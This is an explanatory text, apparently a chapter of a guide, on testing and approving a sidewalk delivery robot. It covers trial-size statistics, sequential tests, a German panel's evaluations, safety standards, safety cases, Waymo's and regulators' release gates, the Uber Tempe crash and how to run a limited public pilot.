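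Abuelsamen's survey of robot hands supports the warning. Of the 113 papers it covers, 89 report tests on a physical robot, and 19 of those don't give the number of trials. Among the papers that give the number of trials per condition, the most common number is 10. Even with 20 trials each, a policy that succeeds 16 times is not statistically distinguishable from one that succeeds 12 times.

Running both policies from the same starting positions makes the comparison more efficient because differences between easy and hard positions largely cancel out. Only positions where one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference if the policies disagree in 30% of pairs. That would give about 17 disagreements, with the better policy succeeding in 14 of them. If the policies were equally good, a split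 this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The 30% is an assumption because published studies don't report how often policies disagree.

A well-run comparison of two policies does not show that either is safe. The Toyota team aimed for tasks on which policies succeed about half the time, because a task that every policy passes cannot show which is better. It also avoided unfamiliar conditions that would have made most runs fail. The delivery robot's makers should keep such conditions in their tests if the robot will meet them on the pavement.

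Showing that failures are rare takes many more trials. Suppose the makers want to show, with 95% confidence, that the robot touches the dummy in fewer than 1% of parked-van trials. A robot that fails exactly 1% of the time must then have no more than a 5% chance of passing. If the makers allow no failures, the number of trials, n, comes from the same calculation as for an injury-free pilot:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 299

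If they allow one failure, they have to add the chance of exactly one:

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 473

Both tests protect the public equally well against a robot that fails 1% of the time, but they treat better robots differently:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 299 trials with no failures | Chance of passing 473 with at most one | Chance of passing 1,818 with at most 11 |
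|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | Over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A robot that fails 0.5% of the time comfortably meets the requirement, yet it fails the 299-trial test 78% of the time. Its makers might spend weeks looking for a fault when the test was too small. At five minutes a trial, 299 trials take about 25 hours and 1,818 take about 150. Before choosing a test length, the makers should estimate the robot's failure rate from earlier trials and calculate its chance of passing. If that chance is low, they can run a longer test or improve the robot first.

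All of these tests assume that the trials are as varied as the encounters the claim covers.

Suppose the makers would accept a robot that never touches the dummy in 299 trials, but after one touch would continue to 473 trials and accept it if there were no more. A robot that fails 1% of the time would then have a 7.6% chance of passing, up from 5% with the 299-trial test alone. The makers can keep this chance just under 5% by planning for the extension. For example, they could accept the robot after 368 trials with no failures or, if there has been exactly one, continue to 497 and accept it if there are no more.

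### Stopping early and scoring partial success

A sequential test is designed for repeated checks, so the robot's makers can look at the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, found that repeating an ordinary fixed-size test as results come in produces too many false positives. They propose STEP, a sequential test for comparing two policies on pass/fail results, with a maximum number of trials set beforehand.

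The number of trials STEP saves depends on how different the policies are. In a towel-folding task, a briefly trained policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a longer-trained one in 92%. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials of each. It reached no decision between two policies for putting a carrot on a plate, which succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each. Across the team's experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

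Scoring partial success can save more. If two robot arms both fail to slice an apple, a pass/fail score treats them as equal, even if one had cored the apple and the other never moved. A graded score gives credit for each completed step. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a sequential test for such scores, called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of the evidence, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies the evidence by:

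1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

The scores and the weight ξ are all between 0 and 1, and the tester sets ξ before seeing the next pair. When the evidence reaches 20, the tester stops and concludes that the new policy is better. If the new policy is no better, each multiplier averages at most 1, so the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks it.

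If ξ is 0.5, the new policy scores 0.9 and the old one scores 0.5, the multiplier is 1.2. Seventeen such pairs in a row would be enough. If the tester scored both attempts as plain failures, the multiplier would be 1, so the pair would add nothing.

Applied to data from the Toyota study, the methods would have needed these numbers of trials:

| Method | Physical trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
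| Fixed number | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP, pass/fail scores | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, graded scores | 286 | 598 |

On the apple-slicing task, the pass/fail tests could not tell the policies apart in 50 trials each, while N-SCORE needed 29 to do so. The improvement over STEP comes mostly from the graded scores. An older sequential method that also used graded scores needed 260 physical trials, slightly fewer than N-SCORE.

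These savings apply only to comparisons. A robot with a perfect record still needs all 299 trials to show a failure rate below 1%, although the makers can stop a failing test early. Graded scores can also reward the wrong thing. A delivery robot that completes 90% of its route and then pins a child against a wall should not score 0.9. The makers could grade how closely and how fast the robot passed people, and count contacts separately.

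### Three robots and a panel

Besides measuring collision rates in physical tests, makers have to check the parts that are supposed to limit harm when a policy fails. In a German project described by Memmesheimer and colleagues, specialists checked these parts on three robots intended for public places. Pepper, a humanoid 1.2 metres tall, recommended books in a library. A waist-high robot from the company Angsa collected cigarette butts and bottle caps in a park, and a sweeping robot from Adlatus cleaned an underpass at Ulm's main station.

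The project ran from 2023 to 2025 in three phases. In the first, the people deploying each robot proposed metrics for its task, its interaction with people, its safety and its business prospects. A panel agreed on the metrics with them at a workshop in Bonn in December 2023. In the second phase, the panel tested the robots at closed sites: a laboratory, an artificial lawn and a cordoned-off part of an underpass in Ulm. In the third, the panel watched the robots work in a public library in Duisburg, outside a museum in Munich and in the Ulm underpass. Each of the six on-site evaluations lasted one day.

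Fifteen people from seven institutions served on the panel, with four to seven present at each event. They included roboticists, psychologists, safety experts and business economists. One person attended every event and briefed the others, which helped keep the scoring consistent. But the panel included representatives of the projects that were deploying the robots, so it was not fully independent. For a decision about public safety, it would be better if those representatives answered questions and left the scoring to others.

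### Emergency stops, edges, people and impacts

The safety experts set a pass/fail criterion for each test beforehand. Pressing the emergency stop button on either cleaning robot stopped it immediately. This shows that the button works, but not how often it would fail. Engineers estimate the failure rate from the design of the circuit and its parts, and express it as a "performance level" under the standard ISO 13849-1. The level a robot needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how long people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The panel ran only functional tests on the sweeper and did not calculate its performance level.

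The delivery robot's makers should also measure how far the robot travels after someone presses the stop button, at top speed, downhill and on wet paving. This distance determines how far away the robot must be when it detects an edge. The Ulm sweeper detected the top of a staircase with its laser scanner and stopped in front of it. A delivery robot that needs 86 cm to stop on wet paving must detect a kerb from more than 86 cm away, even when leaves hide the kerb.

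To test whether a robot detects people, engineers use test pieces, which are simple shapes that stand in for a body or part of one. Standard pieces for optical sensors are cylinders or cones in several finishes. One finish is a black material that reflects only 1.8% of light, much like black corduroy trousers. The sweeper passed a test with a black cylinder.

The stand-ins that the panel built for the park had these shapes:

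| Test piece | Shape |
|---|---|
| Standing five-year-old | 1 m tall, 4.5 cm wide at the bottom and 12 cm wide from the middle up |
| Squatting five-year-old | Cylinder 50 cm tall and 30 cm wide |
| Hiking pole | Pipe 125 cm long and 2 cm wide |

The panel covered the round test pieces in denim or in molleton, a cloth that reflects little light. The pieces look the same from every side, so testers can set them up quickly and repeat the test exactly. The litter robot's camera detected most of the objects, but only its bumper was safety-rated. To test the parked-van conflict, the delivery robot's makers would also need to mount the child-sized piece on a moving platform.

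Because the bumper works only on contact, the panel measured how hard the litter robot hits. It drove the robot at 0.3 metres per second into four devices that imitate the stiffness of different parts of the body and record the force over time. The panel found that the robot hit too hard under remote control, when it moved faster. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the 40 kg delivery robot has 45 joules of kinetic energy, 25 times as much as at 0.3 metres per second.

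The litter robot sometimes turned so sharply that anyone nearby had to move away quickly. This may have been the most obvious hazard to bystanders, but the safety tests didn't cover it. The panel noticed it while assessing how the robot interacted with people, so psychologists and safety experts should compare notes before the end of the day. The delivery robot's makers could place test pieces beside it as well as in front, and make it turn on the spot.

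### Where the standards stop

No safety standard in Germany applies to everyday encounters between robots and the public, according to Memmesheimer and colleagues. EU law on machinery, radio equipment and AI still applies, but it doesn't supply a ready-made set of tests for a robot on a pavement. The panel borrowed from standards for other machines, and the delivery robot's makers would have to do the same:

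| Standard | What the makers could use | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, personal care robots | General safety requirements | Offers little protection for passers-by |
| IEC 63327, commercial floor-cleaning machines | A person-detection test, and recognition that crowds will be nearby | Covers only cleaning machines |
| ISO 3691-4, driverless industrial trucks | Test pieces for a standing and a lying person | Covers workplaces |
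| IEC/TS 62998-1, safety sensors | Information about detecting children | Covers the sensor, not the whole robot |
| ISO/IEC Guide 50, child safety | Advice on how children get hurt | Advises people who write standards and sets no robot tests |

Tests borrowed from standards for other machines can miss some hazards. A robot might pass the cylinder test for a cleaning machine and the force test for a factory arm, but neither test covers a blind pedestrian tripping over it. For each hazard on their list, the makers should record which standard the test came from, or that they invented it. They can then ask an outside safety expert to review the invented tests.

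Some tests, such as those for electrical safety, need a laboratory. The panel considered testing the electrical safety of all three robots but decided this was not feasible during a one-day visit. The delivery robot's makers would have to arrange such tests separately.

### From the closed site to the public

The German robots did similar work in the second and third phases, so the results offer a rare comparison between closed and public sites:

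| Robot | Closed site | Public place |
|---|---|---|
| Library robot | Score of 35.7% in one conversation | 43.2% in one conversation |
| Litter robot | Collected 24 of 31 items, then 18 of 25 | Collected 16 of 23 items, then 15 of 15 |
| Sweeper | Removed 19 of 20 coffee spills and paper pieces in one run | Picked up paper and broken glass but spread the coffee, in one run |

One or two scored runs per event are too few to show whether the robots did better or worse in public. The library robot's score went up, but in the public conversation it repeatedly misunderstood a visitor and never told them where to find the book. The litter robot collected 75% of the items on the closed site and 82% in Munich. In Munich, it collected every item on gravel, with nobody deliberately getting in its way, and 70% on grass.

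The reasons for the failures are more useful than the percentages. On the artificial lawn, most of the items the litter robot missed were unfamiliar, such as rubber bands and cable ties. In the park, it missed litter because it steered around people, and it couldn't suck up bottle caps embedded in the grass, a problem that an artificial lawn laid on concrete could not have revealed. The sweeper had removed all ten coffee spills on the closed site, so its makers had good reason to find out what was different about the public site.

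The public phase also provided little evidence about close encounters between people and the robots. Most people in the park kept their distance from the litter robot. In the underpass, many avoided the sweeper, partly because of the marked area around it.

One result from Munich looks like a serious counting error. During the 41-minute run on the grass, the robot's log recorded 219 collected items, almost 14 times the 16 that the panel counted (10 cigarette butts and 6 bottle caps). Memmesheimer and colleagues describe the difference as nearly tenfold, but that compares the log with the total of 23 in the panel's table. That total is the number of items the panel had scattered, including the 3 butts and 4 caps the robot missed. The total in the table for the closed site, however, leaves out missed items.

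Most of the difference arises because the panel counted only the litter it had scattered in a marked area, while the log covered the whole lawn, which was already littered with cigarette butts. The robot's software also counted an unknown number of rotten leaves as butts. The log may give a rough idea of the robot's workload, but it can't show what share of the litter the robot missed, because that requires knowing how much there was to begin with. The delivery robot's makers could also check their log against a known total, by staging 200 encounters with dummies and seeing how many the log records.

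The original plan included safety checks during the public phase, but the panel ended them after the closed tests, reasoning that the robots had not changed. Memmesheimer and colleagues also say that safety testing in real surroundings was outside the project's scope. Yet they describe the robots as continuously developed and acknowledge that nobody systematically recorded the software versions, so no one can confirm that the robots that met the public were the same as those that had passed the safety tests.

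Even if the robots were identical, the litter robot had moved from an artificial lawn to real grass and gravel, which could affect its stopping distance. The delivery robot's makers can deal with both problems in about a day by having the robot write its software version into every log automatically, and by repeating the emergency stop, kerb and test-piece checks on the pilot district's pavements before it enters service there.

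## Deciding at the gate whether the robot may go among the public

Suppose the delivery robot has finished its closed trials and more than 4,000 supervised trips in the pilot district. Its makers now want it to travel without the colleague who walks beside it. They must first explain in a safety case why they think the robot is safe enough, and someone who didn't build it must look for flaws in their reasoning.

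### Building a safety case, and attacking one

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) points out that industries have often adopted safety cases only after a disaster. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

Favarò and colleagues work at Waymo, and they describe the pattern the company uses. For each test method, a claim names the pass criterion and the risks it addresses. Two smaller claims support it: that the criterion is reasonable, and that the method gives credible evidence that the car meets it. Engineers have to defend both, because excellent evidence is worthless if the criterion is too lenient. Part of the delivery robot's case might look like this:

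| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Release 4.2 rarely touches people who step out from behind parked vans in the pilot district |
| Criterion | Contact in fewer than 1% of trials, which is better than couriers with trolleys managed in the same yard |
| Evidence | 6 contacts in 1,818 closed trials |
| Argument | The trials covered the walking speeds and distances that the makers filmed in the district, and the robot ran release 4.2 throughout |
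| Doubts | The dummy never turns back, and nobody has tested the robot on wet leaves |

The argument is the easiest part to leave out because it seems obvious to the people who ran the trials. Engineers call a doubt that could overturn a claim a "defeater". The makers can answer it with a test, avoid it by restricting the robot, or accept it and record who accepted it.

Reviewers can challenge every row. They might ask whether 1% is good enough near a school, or how many runs the testers abandoned. If the makers filmed the pavements only in term time, the trials may not represent a summer holiday crowd. A hazard that has no claim at all is harder to notice, such as a blind pedestrian falling over the robot while it waits. To find such gaps, reviewers can imagine that the robot has seriously injured someone in the third week of the pilot, write down the most likely explanations, and check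 whether the safety case contains evidence against each.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, a concern that Favarò and colleagues acknowledge. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had left about 40% of its hazards open.

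At Waymo, the team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. The delivery robot's makers could also pay an outside engineer to write a case that the robot is too dangerous to release, and give both cases to whoever decides.

### A gate record on one page

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, so the decision-makers also need a short record of how the robot did against each threshold. Here is an invented one for the delivery robot, with 95% upper confidence bounds:

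| Criterion | Threshold | Result and bound | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts in parked-van trials | Below 1% | 6 in 1,818; bound 0.65% | Pass | None |
| Contacts on dry trips, including those the supervisor prevented | Below 2 per 1,000 trips | 3 in 4,000; bound 1.9 per 1,000 | Pass | None |
| The same, in rain | Below 2 per 1,000 trips | 0 in 240; bound 12.4 per 1,000 | Fail | Dry weather only |
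| Failures to give way to a wheelchair user | Below 2% of trials | 0 in 110; bound 2.7% | Fail | Finish the 149 planned trials first |
| People who step into the road to get past | Below 5 per 1,000 trips | 9 in 4,000; bound 3.9 per 1,000 | Pass | No waiting on the two narrowest streets |
| Serious faults still open | None | None | Pass | Check again on launch day |

The robot had no failures in the rain or wheelchair trials, but neither row passes because the makers have too little evidence to rule out an unacceptable failure rate. They can keep the robot indoors when it is wet, but they can't keep wheelchair users off the pavement, so the pilot can't start yet. If the robot completes the remaining 39 wheelchair trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate around wheelchair users will drop to just under 2%, and the pilot can start in dry weather.

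The same page should list the software version, the date the makers set the thresholds, the names of the people who decided, the doubts they accepted, and any disagreement among them. If the robot later hurts someone, investigators can see what the makers knew.

### How Waymo decides

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of its own gate. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that the company applies to each new release. They fall roughly into three groups:

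| Group | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and verified the remedies |
| | Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed a measurable test |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Results against a model driver when someone else starts the conflict |
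| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | Stops, slow driving and breakdowns that obstruct others |
| | Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of breaches |
| | Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High-severity assessment | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how often new dangers of this kind turn up |
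| Handling problems | Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, each judged by its worst plausible outcome |
| | Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| | Field safety | Whether monitoring can catch new dangers and suspend the service |

Some of these criteria concern the company's work more than the car's driving. To assess system safety, for example, Waymo checks whether its engineers have completed the planned analyses and how thorough those analyses were. This matters because a car can have a good driving record even if its developers have overlooked a brake fault that hasn't happened yet.

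Three levels of staff at Waymo take part in the decision. Each test method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports how the release performed. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the reports and recommends whether to approve the release. A Safety Board makes the final decision and also approves the targets, which the company sets before each evaluation. The board can limit its approval to certain places or a number of miles.

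Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into one score, so Waymo's decision-makers weigh the twelve results using both numbers and expert judgement. No criterion formally outranks the others. Waymo doesn't necessarily consider a release unsafe if it misses one target, although single events have blocked releases in the past.

This flexibility is reasonable if a missed target reflects a flaw in the test, but it also lets the board approve a release that a fixed threshold would have stopped. Outsiders can't judge whether the board uses this discretion well, because Favarò and colleagues don't disclose the targets, the results for any release, or the reasons for past refusals. They say that industry and regulators need to agree on what to measure before they can agree on minimum benchmarks. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* also says that the industry has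 no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

A small robot company can't copy all of this, but it can separate the roles. The engineer who ran the wheelchair trials can present the results, but someone else should decide whether they are good enough.

### California's permits

In California, a company also needs the state's permission at each stage. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, summarised in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company tests with a safety driver in the vehicle, then without one, and only after that applies to offer a commercial service. It must complete at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles and 10,000 for low-speed ones.

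Under the California DMV's testing rules, a company must test its vehicles in controlled conditions before it tests them on public roads, and those conditions must resemble the intended operating domain as closely as practicable. Its application for driverless testing must describe a safety case that covers matters such as the design, the tests, cybersecurity and the work of remote staff. The company must also report its mileage, collisions, hard braking and system failures.

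The mileage requirement proves very little by itself. If a car covers 50,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of:

3 / 50,000 = 1 crash per 16,700 miles

If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 18 times the rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in US police records. A car that crashed at five times the police-recorded rate would still have a 44% chance of a clean record over 50,000 miles. Even this weak conclusion requires a clean record, and the rules set no maximum number of crashes for the 50,000 miles. For a heavy vehicle with 500,000 clean miles, the upper bound is 6 crashes per million miles.

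California is the only state to require a specific number of test miles, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. The required 50,000 miles is a short distance for a large company. Companies with testing permits together drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). At that pace, they would cover 50,000 miles in about two days.

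The requirement is still useful as a minimum amount of driving. A fault that appears on average once in 10,000 miles has more than a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 50,000 miles. The company also has to drive throughout its intended operating domain, so it can't qualify by repeating one easy route. But it has to make the argument about rarer and more serious harm in the safety case.

How well a gate review works depends on what the reviewers see. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies must describe how their evidence supports their case, but don't have to submit all of it, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous". The agency also declines to prescribe one safety standard, because no single standard covers the whole system. It can ask for more information and consult outside experts. Reviewers would need to use those powers to find an abandoned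 trial or a change of software, since they would probably miss both if they read only the company's description.

The agency also stopped requiring companies to report every time a test driver switched off the automated system, because routine and precautionary takeovers revealed little about safety. Companies now report only takeovers that follow a system failure. This removes some of the incentive to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, but it also leaves out cases where the system was working as designed and was about to hit someone. Makers of delivery robots should record those cases.

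At the last stage, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to certify that it is satisfied, based on its tests, that its vehicles are safe to deploy. The DMV must still approve the application and can later restrict the size of the fleet or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Inside Global Tech.

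According to Sidley, the SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress in May 2026, would bar states from restricting the introduction of automated vehicles if the manufacturer has developed a safety case. If the bill passed in that form, it would matter a great deal who checks the safety case.

### Approval in the UK, the EU and under UN rules

European governments usually check a vehicle before it goes on sale, whereas US federal law lets manufacturers certify their own, as Nolte and colleagues explain. The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers have to document their tests and conclude that the system is free from unreasonable risk. As adopted, the rules covered only small series of up to 1,500 cars of each type a year.

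The UN rules of June 2026 go further by making the safety case a central part of approval. They will probably take effect in early 2027, because a new regulation under the UN agreement on type approval normally comes into force after a six-month period in which countries can object. Countries such as the United States, which belong to a different UN agreement, would have to write the requirements into their own law.

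Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full act in the second half of 2027 and to allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026. A company running a taxi-like pilot needs a permit and, in most places, the consent of the local licensing authority.

None of the four systems bases the decision on a crash rate alone, and all rely on someone judging whether the company has made its case. They differ mainly in how much an authority checks before the public meets the vehicle. All four cover road vehicles, so the makers of a pavement robot would probably have to agree on conditions with the local council, but they could still follow California's order of stages. The delivery robot would need almost 3,000 hours at top speed to meet California's 10,000-mile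 minimum for low-speed vehicles. Ten robots working ten hours a day would take about a month.

### How strict the gate should be

A strict gate can also lead to more deaths if it delays a machine that is safer than the people it replaces. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this argument about driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They modelled US road deaths under hundreds of possible futures and compared two policies. One allowed sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

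The immediate benefit of making cars 10% safer is modest. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so if these safer cars covered a tenth of all miles, they would prevent about 400 deaths a year. Saving many more lives depends on how quickly the cars improve and how many people use them. If developers can improve their cars just as fast in simulation and on small fleets, early release to everyone saves fewer lives.

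Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the best-known critics of this kind of reasoning, objects that companies justify present risks with future benefits they haven't shown they can deliver. Kalra and Groves's model treats the car's safety as known, but a regulator has to estimate it. Kalra's earlier work with Paddock implies that regulators can't do this before release if they measure safety by deaths. Detecting a 10% improvement would take roughly four times as many miles as detecting the 20% improvement they considered, so a car that its makers believe is 10% safer could easily be 10% more dangerous.

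Koopman also objects to judging safety only by total harm, because the total can hide a shift of risk from drivers to pedestrians. He and William Widen have proposed a broader definition of safety that includes harm to society as well as physical and financial damage. Nolte and colleagues share the concern but reply that existing definitions of risk already allow for it.

His other concern is trust, since a bad crash could set back the technology and delay the benefits that early release was supposed to bring. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. But Waymo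 kept expanding, so the loss of trust seems to have hurt Cruise much more than driverless cars in general.

Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so a long delay would probably have led to more injuries. But this improvement is much larger than the 10% that Kalra and Groves considered sufficient, and Waymo achieved it while expanding city by city, so its record is poor evidence for releasing cars that are barely better than the average driver.

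An early but small release is probably sensible for self-driving cars, with strict limits on exposure until the evidence improves. The case for releasing the delivery robot quickly is much weaker. Deliveries by human couriers cause few deaths, so a month's delay to finish the wheelchair trials would cost the robot's makers money but is unlikely to result in a death.

### How gates fail

Suppose the makers have announced that the pilot starts on Monday, but on Friday the robot is still 39 wheelchair trials short. One manager points out that the robot, whose bound is 2.7%, would already pass if the threshold were 3% instead of 2%. Another suggests a waiver, a signed permission to go ahead without meeting the criterion. The reviewer who could refuse reports to the head of the product team, who promised the Monday launch.

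In this example, the makers chose 2% before they knew the result, and the only new information is the launch date. They could still argue for accepting 3% without lying, because the robot hasn't failed a single wheelchair trial and 3% may sound almost as good as 2%. A waiver may occasionally be justified, for example if a test rig is broken and other evidence covers the same hazard. It should have an expiry date and a restriction that reduces the risk, and the person who signs it should gain nothing from the launch.

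Such weaknesses combined on the night of 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation report in November 2019.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier movement with each change. Uber hadn't designed the system to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent the car from braking for false alarms. While its own system was driving, Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking.

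These choices left the safety driver as the main protection, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two to one a few months earlier. It could have checked recordings to see whether its drivers were watching the road, but rarely did. The NTSB also found that the company lacked staff with a background in safety management, and that Arizona had done too little to oversee the tests.

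The NTSB reported no moved threshold or formal waiver. The evidence of schedule pressure comes from The New York Times, which reported days after the crash that Uber's team was preparing a demonstration ride for the chief executive and that some employees had raised concerns about using only one person per car. Uber removed several protections without requiring anyone to show that the remaining one would work, which seems to have been a more basic failure than a badly run gate.

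A short safety case for the test programme would have had to include the claim that a person alone at night in a car that usually drives itself will keep watching the road. A reviewer with the authority to stop the tests could have asked for the recordings.

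## Running the limited public pilot

Once the delivery robot has passed the gate, it travels through the district with nobody beside it to step in. Its makers have predicted how often it will touch people, and the pilot is their first chance to check that prediction under these conditions. To do so, they need to run the pilot as an experiment and write the plan before the first trip.

### The protocol

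| Item | Plan for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the contact rate much higher than the predicted 1 per 1,000 trips, and how often do the robots need help? |
| Place and hours | The pilot district, 9.30 am to 3 pm, to avoid the school run |
| Weather | Dry |
| Speed | 1.0 metre per second |
| Robots | Two for the first 500 trips, then four |
| Exposure | 2,500 trips |
| Supervision | Remote assistants who can stop a robot or help it when it is stuck |
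| Data | Every trip, contact and intervention, with recordings from 30 seconds before until staff have collected or released the robot |
| End | After 13 weeks, even if the robots have made fewer trips |

The question is modest because 2,500 trips are too few to answer a harder one. The makers could show with 95% confidence that the contact rate is below the threshold of 2 per 1,000 trips only if the robots touched no more than one person. If the true rate is the predicted 1 per 1,000, the chance of that is only 29%. But the makers can find out whether the rate is several times higher than they expected, and they can measure common events, such as calls for help, quite precisely.

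Chicago has run a pilot of pavement delivery robots since late 2024. According to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, the city's transport department wants to know whether the robots can safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other people on the pavement. The answer depends on how many trips the city expects the robots to replace and how much inconvenience it would accept.

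An end date keeps a pilot from becoming permanent by default. Chicago's pilot ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*.

The plan should also limit the data the makers keep. Coco, one of the two companies in Chicago, has robots with five cameras that record constantly, and it uses the video to develop autonomous navigation. The delivery robot's makers could delete ordinary footage after a month and keep only recordings of incidents, since passers-by never agreed to supply training data.

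### How exposure limits bound the harm

The makers can estimate the harm from a pilot before it starts:

expected injuries = trips × contacts per trip × share of contacts that injure someone

To be cautious, the makers use the upper bound from the supervised trips, 1.9 contacts per 1,000 trips, instead of the predicted rate. Suppose one contact in 50 causes an injury that needs medical treatment, and the makers will accept at most 0.1 expected injuries. The pilot can then include at most 0.1/(0.0019 × 0.02), or about 2,600 trips. With the cap at 2,500, the chance of at least one such injury is about 9%.

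The least certain figure is the estimate that one contact in 50 causes an injury, because the supervised trips produced only three contacts. If the rate is one in ten, the chance of an injury rises to 38%. The cap on trips doesn't make an injury less severe, but the lower speed helps by cutting the robot's kinetic energy from 45 joules to 20.

Waymo sets similar limits each time it approves new software for its driverless cars. As Favarò and colleagues explain, the company caps the fleet's total mileage and divides it among cities. It may allow less driving in a city where it is less sure of the car's performance, for example because heavy rain is more common there. The approval can also exclude difficult conditions, such as denser fog. Waymo introduces the release gradually across the fleet and monitors the cars more closely at first to check that they perform as predicted. If they don't,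 it can suspend all or part of the service, and it has restricted a running service after a single event. Waymo does not publish the mileage caps.

Pavement robots can start on an even smaller scale. In April 2026, the company Avride began work in Arlington, Virginia, with at least one robot mapping an area with a two-mile radius. This phase was expected to last about two weeks (Egitto, 2026, *Self-driving delivery robots begin exploring the sidewalks of Arlington*).

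The number of robots needs its own cap, because several robots together can cause problems that one robot would not cause alone, however many trips it made. In August 2026 several Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement as they left their station for the day. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that the company blamed a "deployment error" that made them all reroute at once.

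### What remote staff can and cannot do

A remote assistant can help a robot that is stuck behind a bin, but usually can't react fast enough to prevent a sudden collision. If the video arrives 0.3 seconds late and the assistant takes a second to react, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels almost 2 metres before it starts to brake. At the pilot's lower speed, it still travels 1.3 metres. The makers therefore shouldn't count the assistant as protection against a child who runs out from behind a van.

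Watching a robot that rarely needs help is also tiring. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began missing more jumps within the first half hour. The makers could rotate their assistants every 30 minutes and stage a few problems without warning to measure how quickly the assistants respond. Slower responses late in a shift would mean that the shift is too long.

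An alert assistant may still be busy with another robot. Suppose each robot needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more robots will then need help at once 1% of the time in a fleet of two, 5% in a fleet of four, and 26% in a fleet of ten. Problems aren't always independent, as the Coco pile-up showed, so a second assistant should be on call when the fleet grows.

### What would have happened without the intervention

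A simple count of interventions is a poor measure of safety, although some writers have used it as one. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on safety systems for self-driving cars, cites California's published figures for each company's "miles between disengagements" as evidence that the cars could travel only a short distance without human help.

The makers can estimate how many contacts the assistants prevented by replaying each intervention in simulation. They load the recording up to the moment before the assistant acted, remove the assistant's command, and let the robot's policy continue. They repeat this perhaps 100 times with small variations, because neither the policy nor the pedestrian would behave the same way every time. The share of replays that end in contact is an estimate of the chance that the assistant prevented one.

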